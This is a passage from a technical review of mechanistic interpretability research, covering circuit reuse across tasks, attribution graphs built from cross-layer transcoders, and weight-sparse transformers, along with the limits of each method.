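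Which computations these circuits capture depends on the counterfactual prompts. For the science questions, Li and Subramani made these prompts by reordering the answers so that a different letter became correct. The resulting circuits therefore concern how the model finds and outputs the right letter. They may leave out the parts that supply the scientific knowledge, because the same answer is right in both versions.

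The indirect-object task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit leaves accuracy on the task unchanged. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the task in GPT-2 small relied on attention heads, which a neuron circuit doesn't include. The logical expressions are uninformative in Gemma 2 2B because the model gets 51% of them right and guessing would get 50%, so it has almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

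### The shared core

Li and Subramani next split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the components found in only one circuit, then removed each set separately. They counted only components that ranked in the top 10% on all 1,000 prompts. Removing the shared core caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But when they removed the components exclusive to addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

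They suggest that the remaining exclusive parts are either noise from the attribution method or relevant but unable to support the task by themselves. The strict threshold may also have excluded useful parts. For example, if a model uses different heads for "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", neither set of heads appears on every prompt. Self-repair could hide the effect of removing other useful parts.

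To find out what the shared parts do, Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that belong to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, now with the original threshold of half the prompts. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which they left for future work. The other three are attention heads, whose attention they recorded on 16 prompts per task:

- Head 10 in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common way for a head to do little.
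- Head 18 in layer 15 gives 74% to the body of the prompt. It attends strongly to digits in addition, truth values in logic and names in the indirect-object task.
- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the body, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer letters more than about 90% of heads do.

The head in layer 15 seems to read whatever the question depends on. Someone who studied only the indirect-object task would have described it as a head that attends to names. But the evidence consists only of observations of attention, and Li and Subramani call the case study preliminary.

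### Other scores and other units

The shared core also depends on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average component overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so the scoring method affects which components are in a circuit more than the task does. With RelP, the overlap between tasks falls from about 0.38 to nearly zero when a component has to appear on every prompt. Both methods support the contrast between components and neurons, but they give different lists of the model's general-purpose parts.

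In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to be easier to interpret than neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

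These results are also preliminary. The autoencoders fail to reproduce 6% to 53% of the variance in the model's activations, depending on the layer, and the experiment leaves the rest in place when it removes features. Still, the features help explain the indirect-object result. Removing the 256 features that recur across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that those that select the name vary between prompts. If so, a circuit limited to recurring parts can exclude the very parts that select the answer.

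### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared tasks whose relationships are known in advance. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten string operations and combinations of them, so the ten circuits cover nearly everything the model does. Nobody can list the tasks of a large language model this completely. Six of the operations take a single string. Given A B C D, "copy" returns it unchanged, "echo" adds another D, "repeat" returns the string twice, "reverse" gives D C B A, "swap" gives D B C A and "shift" gives B C D A. The other four join two strings or delete one of them.

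To find a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that keeps some neuron activations and replaces the rest with averages. Training favors masks that preserve the model's output and keep few activations. The circuits keep from 13% of the activations (for copying) to 39% (for putting the second string before the first). They then kept only one operation's circuit and tested it on the other operations. The table shows how often the output was exactly right.

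| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Circuits for operations that involve copying can also copy, but the copy circuit can't do their tasks. Circuits for similar operations generally overlap more. Reverse, swap and shift all rearrange the string, and their circuits overlap by 0.36 to 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for random circuits of the same size. Yet these three circuits mostly fail at each other's tasks, so sharing many neurons is evidently not enough to make circuits interchangeable.

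A circuit that fails at another operation may still contain the parts for it. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copy circuit on swap prompts, they fixed the rest of the model at its average values on copy prompts, and those averages may cause later layers to copy. The circuit did keep copying. Its output distribution matched the full model's fairly well over the whole string (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all (0.01) at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

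Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Separately, the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 6% and 0% accuracy, but the combined circuit reached 78%. Accuracy on repeat fell from 86% to 69%. Mondorf and colleagues see some degree of modularity in these results. But it isn't obvious why combining repeat and reverse should produce echo, and they offer only a tentative explanation, that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards those of another operation.

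### Parts that every task needs

Removing one task's circuit can make two tasks look related even when keeping only that circuit makes them look unrelated. Suppose task A uses parts M and a, while task B uses M and b. Removing A's circuit ruins both tasks because both need M, so the specificity gap is zero. Keeping only A's circuit lets the model do A but not B, because b is missing.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found signs of such an arrangement when they compared ten tasks, from agreement to naming capitals, in five models. Every circuit included every MLP block, but the median overlap between two tasks' edges was only 0.11. Leaving out the edges that all circuits shared at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the overlap only to 0.10. Circuits also did badly on tasks other than their own,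 with median faithfulness scores between 0.01 and 0.14, depending on the types of task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by the same three researchers, introduced this test and also reports low edge overlap between most tasks. So different tasks may send different information through the same MLP blocks, and removing whole blocks, as Li and Subramani do, can't show this difference.

The shared blocks seem to process information that matters for many kinds of answer. They probably don't just write the same vector every time, since a block that did would have an attribution score of zero. The specificity gap under EAP-IG also stays near zero when averages replace the activations, a change that would not affect a constant contribution.

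This result counts against the claim that a task's circuit is the part of the model dedicated to that task, and against any plan to disable addition by removing its component circuit. It is compatible with the weaker claim that the circuit takes part in computing the answer on the task's prompts. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be a strength, since general operations for retrieving and combining information could help the model with unfamiliar problems. They also caution against inferring a shared algorithm from shared components, because unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions share components too. Earlier researchers had made that inference when they found that GPT-2 medium used many of the same heads for the indirect-object task and for questions about coloured objects.

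Researchers who study a single task can't tell which parts of its circuit are general, because parts that serve every task and parts used only for this one can both pass a test of necessity. Neuroscientists address a similar problem by comparing brain activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of non-words, to exclude regions needed for reading anything. Circuit researchers can likewise compare a circuit with those of unrelated tasks. But this shows generality only across the tasks compared, and three of Li and Subramani's six tasks require the model to pick a letter.

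## Attribution graphs built from features learned on broad text

MLP blocks take part in very different tasks, but a whole block is too large a unit to show what it contributes to each. Researchers at Anthropic have used much smaller units, which a second network learns from broad text before anyone chooses a behaviour to explain. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* and test it mainly on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The approach lies between a task circuit and a whole-network decomposition, because it uses the same units for every input but each explanation covers only one prompt.

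### Replacing the MLP blocks

The second network is a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues train to imitate the model's MLP blocks. They call its units features. Each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

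Here x(ℓ) is the vector at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) contains the directions that the features look for, and a(ℓ) is the list of their activations. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The matrices D contain the directions in which the features write, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the block's real output y(ℓ). Training minimises the sum of two terms:

- the squared error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², added up over all layers
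- λ × tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ), added up over all features i

The second term penalises activity. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading passages of text on which it is active.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised error is about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights, but a transcoder is a separate network and could compute the right outputs differently from the model.

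A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block and leaves attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement has the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the easy tokens that worried Bushnaq don't inflate the score. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor substitute. Its errors also build up, because each layer receives slightly wrong output from earlier layers.

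### An exact match on one prompt

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the original. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP block's. If an MLP block writes 10 in some direction and the features write only 8, the error node adds the missing 2. They also freeze every head's attention weights and the normalisation at their values on this prompt.

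The exact match isn't evidence that the features are right, because error nodes would produce it even if the features were useless. It also holds only for this prompt. On another prompt, the missing amount might be −1, and adding 2 would make the imitation worse. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, describes the imitation as identical to the original model "only on the given input".

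The attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect one another. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Because attention is frozen, the effect of a source s on a target t is a simple product:

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) measures how much of what s writes arrives in the direction that t reads, either directly or through the frozen heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. If two features contribute 1.5 and 1.1 and an error node contributes 0.4, the input is 3.0, and the 13% from the error node is unexplained.

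A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the sizes of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1 and put the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes. Finally, they manually group features with similar roles into supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams.

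Error nodes leave part of the graph unexplained, and two scores measure how much is explained. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the 18-layer model on "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness is 0.80 and replacement is 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training such transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Pruning lowers completeness because removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness is 0.87 in a graph of 236 nodes and 0.70 in the default graph of 55.

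### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. They could check the features' labels unusually well here, because they recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The main steps in the graph are:

1. Features at the two numbers represent their last digits and their approximate sizes.
2. At the equals sign, some features respond to a single number, for example to adding something that ends in 9 or something near 57.
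3. Other features respond to a combination. One is active when a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 are added, and another when the numbers are near 36 and near 60. The researchers call these lookup table features.
4. The combination of 6 and 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5, and the combination of approximate sizes activates features for a sum near 92.
5. These features together promote 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

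Step 3 is necessary because a feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers before applying its threshold. This limits what one step can do, as with the four strings in the argument over skip-trigrams. A feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it could not detect only sums of 5.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value, hold the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at the resulting values, and let the later layers respond while attention stays frozen. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 became much weaker, those for a sum near 92 were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98.

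That answer supports the division into two pathways, but the graph doesn't predict the exact error. Keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself would explain the answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same rule, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues then found the same lookup table feature active in texts that hardly look like arithmetic. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This change could be predicted from the feature's label, which came from plain sums, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. A circuit search on arithmetic prompts alone could not have shown that the feature is also used in citations. It remains unclear how the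 model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

### What the graph can miss

Some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed, because when one feature writes directly into another feature's input and attention is frozen, changing the first must change the second in line with the edge between them. Interventions test the graph only through their indirect effects, where one feature acts through another, and their effect on the final output. Researchers also usually try an intervention at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect.

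Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured agreement more systematically. In 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which. They also made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Over more layers, the responses increasingly diverged, especially in size. This is a serious problem for an explanation with several steps, because the later steps are the ones that need testing.

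The cross-layer design may contribute to the problem. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer gives a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with early features that write to many layers at once. The resulting graph is shorter, but it is wrong if the original model uses the chain.

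Freezing attention creates a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". For the indirect-object task, a graph would probably also show "Mary" leading to "Mary" and leave out the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues' circuit is much narrower, but it explains why those other heads attend where they do.

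Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal.

### Choosing which prompts to publish

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They draw their detailed case studies from these successes, and they call the cases a "biased sample" and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Even in these cases, the mechanisms they highlight are only a small fraction of what the model does.

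A single successful case can prove that a mechanism exists. If replacing the features for Texas with features for California makes the model name Sacramento instead of Austin, then the model can use a representation of the state to find its capital. That conclusion would hold even if a hundred other attempts failed. But the case doesn't show how often the model works this way, and neither would twenty more that researchers selected because they succeeded.

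The selection can also distort the picture of how models work in general. Suppose the decisive step happens in MLP blocks on 30 of 100 prompts and in attention on the other 70, and the method gives insight on 24 of the MLP prompts and 1 of the attention prompts. Its success rate is then 25%, and 96% of its successes depend on MLP blocks, compared with 30% of all prompts. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is likely because the method freezes attention. Someone who read only the published cases could easily conclude that models mostly compute through chains of readable features.

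The figure of a quarter is hard to interpret because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying" and chose which prompts to try. The rate on randomly chosen text could be quite different. Wang and colleagues chose a task likely to have a readable circuit, but here researchers can also choose prompts after seeing the graphs, which makes the selection harder to correct for.

Results are more informative when they come with a count of the attempts. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming couplets and found features for the planned rhyme word, active before the line begins, in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This shows that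 the intervention works on poems nobody had selected for their graphs, but not how often the model plans without it.

Readers can also look beyond the selected cases. Ameisen and colleagues link to graphs for randomly sampled prompts, and Anthropic has released its tools along with graphs that it had not yet analysed. These graphs aren't labelled by whether they explain anything, so someone still has to identify the failures.

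### Reading many graphs at once

Finding the failures by hand is slow, since annotating a graph can take one or two hours. Comparing graphs is also difficult because the features are often too specific. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each graph would show a supernode for saying "during", but with different features inside it.

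Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *ADAG* that earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human interpretation. They group features automatically by comparing what affects each feature and what each feature affects, and they use language models to write and score a description of each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another method, which groups features by comparing their activity on related prompts.

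The largest of these recent tests, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), uses a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature and sorts the descriptions into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu applied it to Gemma 2 2B, with a separate transcoder for each layer. On 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step (here, Texas) 97 times. In two of the other three graphs, the method missed relevant features that were present, and the third had none. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it had the opposite effect.

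Someone who had seen only the Dallas graph could therefore have predicted the intermediate step on nearly all the other prompts, which is good evidence that the published example was not a fluke. But the researchers built a new graph for every prompt and measured whether the step recurred. They didn't test whether one graph predicts the model's behaviour on another prompt. The step was also present on questions the model got wrong, so its presence doesn't mean the answer will be right. All 100 prompts ask for the same kind of two-step recall, which is an easier test than ordinary text.

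Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. They used GPT-5.4's ratings of how interesting each graph was to choose 10 for human review, and found two of those interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand, and a graph can explain a prediction without being interesting, so these counts don't measure how often the method succeeds. In one of the two, features for rivers were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning to name a river. A simpler possibility is that features for rivers help to predict "Fork" without any plan, because "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to recover the structure that Ameisen and colleagues had found.

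### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues would ultimately like a single graph that is valid for every input. Part of it already exists, because the direct connection between two features depends only on the transcoder's weights. If feature i writes the vector Dᵢ(ℓ) to layer ℓ, and feature j reads the direction Eⱼ, the virtual weight between them is

V(i→j) = (sum of Dᵢ(ℓ) over the layers from i up to the one before j) · Eⱼ

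The dot stands for the inner product, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Since there are far more features than dimensions in the model's vector, most pairs of directions can't be perpendicular. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the directions for A and B have an inner product of −0.5, although A and B rarely occur together. With millions of features, some of these accidental weights are large. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many had no clear relation to games.

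If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them makes no difference there. One remedy is therefore to scale each weight by how much the source is active when the target is. This gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(i→j) = E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ] × V(i→j)

E is an average over a large sample of text, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Because weakly active features often respond to unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to strong activations of the target, called target-weighted ERA (TWERA):

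TWERA(i→j) = (E[aⱼ × aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) × V(i→j)

Suppose the games feature has an activation of 2 on 10 tokens of a sample and is inactive on the rest. A frisbee feature connects to it with a weight of 0.5 and has an activation of 1 on 8 of those 10 tokens. A chemistry feature connects to it with a weight of 5 but is never active on the same tokens. TWERA is then (16/20) × 0.5 = 0.4 for frisbee and 0 × 5 = 0 for chemistry. In the real example, many more of the top connections made sense after this weighting.

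Now suppose that the sample contains many chemistry quizzes, so that the chemistry feature has an activation of 1 on 5 of the 10 tokens. Its TWERA rises to (10/20) × 5 = 2.5, well above frisbee's, though no weight in the model or the transcoder has changed. The weighted graph therefore describes the model on a particular body of text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also criticizes TWERA for depending on the dataset and so not being fully based on weights.

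In Olah's comparison with proteins, the virtual weights are the table of affinities and TWERA is closer to the table of blockers, so an unusual prompt may activate a connection that TWERA leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues checked 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together. They think this suggests interference but is not conclusive, since the sample may have missed the texts where these weights matter.

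The weighting also handles suppression badly. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. If the suppression always worked, the two would never be active together, and TWERA would assign zero to the connection that causes it. TWERA can also give a high value to a connection with a tiny virtual weight because the features are often active together. Both measures leave out any influence that passes through attention heads.

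Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they used the unweighted virtual weights but looked only at features that are active on two-digit sums. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The result covers thousands of sums instead of one, but the researchers had to choose addition before they could interpret the weights.

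## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights, read by task and as a whole

Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most weights between their features only after choosing addition as the task, because many of the other connections looked accidental. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent such connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, then looked for task circuits in them. Because these models have so few connections, other researchers have also tried to read them one weight at a time, without choosing a task.

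### Training with few connections

The models have much the same architecture as GPT-2. Most have eight layers and represent each token by 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. They learn to predict Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each neuron in a weight-sparse transformer reads from and writes to only a few channels, whereas each neuron in an ordinary (dense) transformer reads from and writes to all of them.

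The main change to training is that after each update, Gao and colleagues keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, a tiny matrix that may keep two weights would go from 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. If the next update adds 0.8 to the third weight, that weight replaces −0.7, so training also determines which connections exist. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and falls over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also limit activations, so that only about a quarter can be nonzero at once.

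This should make superposition less useful. Storing three features in two neurons, as in the earlier example, takes five nonzero weights, while giving each feature its own neuron takes only three. A dense model has a fixed number of neurons and no penalty for extra connections, so it benefits from sharing neurons. In a sparse model, connections are limited, and the researchers can add neurons without adding nonzero weights.

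One part of the model stays dense. It is a table of which tokens usually follow which, and the model adds the current token's row to its output. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### A circuit for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

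Their circuits are much finer than the indirect-object circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, the researchers give each node a switch. A node that is on works normally, and a node that is off always outputs its average over the training text. They then train the switches, but not the weights, to minimise

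(loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. A switch has no slope to follow, so they use the slope of a smooth curve in its place. From the result they take the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The same nodes stay on for every prompt and at every token.

Averaging over all kinds of Python code makes this test more demanding than Wang and colleagues' ablation, which kept whatever the prompts of a template had in common. The broader average carries no such information, so the circuit has to supply whatever the task needs. Gao and colleagues also argue against replacing activations with those from a counterfactual prompt. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the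 part of the model that tracks the name, and a search for the circuit would leave that part out. Early experiments with such swaps gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

Leo Gao called the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent" in a forum post announcing the work, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025). He meant that one circuit serves every prompt in a task, as the indirect-object circuit does, not that it covers the whole model.

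### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Given code such as print("hello, the model has to choose between a double and a single quotation mark, each followed by a closing bracket. It does so in two steps:

1. At the token that opens the string, two neurons in the first MLP block become active. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
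2. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in a later layer looks for the first neuron's signal and copies the second neuron's. A positive value favours the double mark and a negative value the single one.

For example, suppose the head's attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The opening mark's weight is proportional to e⁵ ≈ 148 and each other token's to 1, so the opening mark gets 148/158, or 94%, of the attention. If the second neuron's signal there is +2, the head writes about +1.9. For a single mark, the signal is −2 and the head writes about −1.9.

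The circuit explains why the head attends where it does, which an attribution graph with frozen attention can't do. It also needs no labels for groups of features, since each node is one number in the model itself.

Gao and colleagues then looked at the same parts on all kinds of training text and found that some, but not all, keep a single meaning across it. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model. Closing strings uses only 9 of them, so studying that task doesn't show what the other 32 do.

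### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. One head attends about equally to every token, so it averages a signal that is high at opening brackets. A later head writes "]]" if this average is above a threshold.

Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested list, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 40 tokens has an average of 2/40, or 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket. We would also expect it to write two brackets after a flat list if an earlier comment contains stray opening brackets.

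The full model, with nothing ablated, made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The full model's mistakes are stronger evidence for the circuit than its score on the task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict them on inputs that the task didn't include. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by repeating Mary's name, but their circuit didn't make the full model's errors.

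To get such a simple account of bracket counting, Gao and colleagues removed some parts by hand and scaled up others that seemed to do the same work. They warn that this can hide superposition, and checked for it in this case. The simplified circuit also leaves many connections aside:

| Task | Edges in the drawn circuit | All edges of the parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 41 |
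| Counting brackets | 4 | 283, and 1,217 more on parts left out of the drawing |
| Tracking a variable's type | – | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit without task data, by starting from its parts and following their edges. They think this would probably be difficult for bracket counting and may be difficult for variable types. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the other 17 tasks are unlikely to be easier.

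### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Averaged over the tasks, pruning gives circuits about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. If 20 nodes feed into 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a model with one in ten weights nonzero has about 40, even though the two circuits contain the same number of nodes. Comparing node counts would therefore be a better test of whether the sparse model uses fewer parts.

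The circuits are also necessary in the full model, since ablating only their nodes severely harms performance on the task. But they don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Gao and colleagues took as their guide. To pass, a circuit must still work when an irrelevant node's activation is replaced with its value on any other text, not just with its average, and early results suggested that this was much harder. The test also requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which holds for only some tasks.

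A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. If the model's total size stays fixed, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a leading commercial model this way. Gao aims for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. In a comment on Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and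 two attention channels.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The experiment doesn't show that dense models normally develop the same circuits, because it covered only two hand-picked nodes and the sparse model had been trained to imitate the dense one.

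### When pruning creates the circuit

Early in 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained sparse models on short English stories and repeated the pruning on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person, a simplified indirect-object task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Circuit size was measured in nodes this time. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

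The researcher then replaced the correct answers in the pronoun task with nonsense, so that the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its score would wrongly conclude that the model contains a mechanism for the nonsense rule.

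This is possible because choosing which nodes to ablate is a form of training. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30 nodes, and the search selects for a set whose output fits the answers. If it switches off some nodes but keeps others that they normally offset, the remaining nodes may do something the full model never does.

Normalisation makes this easier. Before computing its output, the model rescales its vector to a standard length. Suppose the vector has length 100 and one node contributes 1 in the direction of the right answer, which is 0.01 of the total. If pruning removes most other nodes and the length falls to 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5. When the researcher held the scaling at its original values, circuits with the same loss were much larger.

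The circuits for the real tasks also differ from the full model in ways their scores don't reflect. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the person's name before the model chooses a pronoun. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every word, but it still works because the only signals left for it to copy are strong on names and very weak elsewhere. Another node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. A third node separates questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on the pruned model would therefore describe effects of pruning rather than what these nodes do in the full model.

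The clearest failure is on prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the right answer is "her". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite of the pronoun for the second. These rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. The full model gets 89% of the original prompts right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't be using the second rule alone.

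The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and accepted the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these assigned almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the wrong rule. Their scores on the original prompts did not distinguish them from the others. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests did not establish whether the model or the search caused a failure. Here the full model handles the same-gender prompts, so the failure comes from the circuit.

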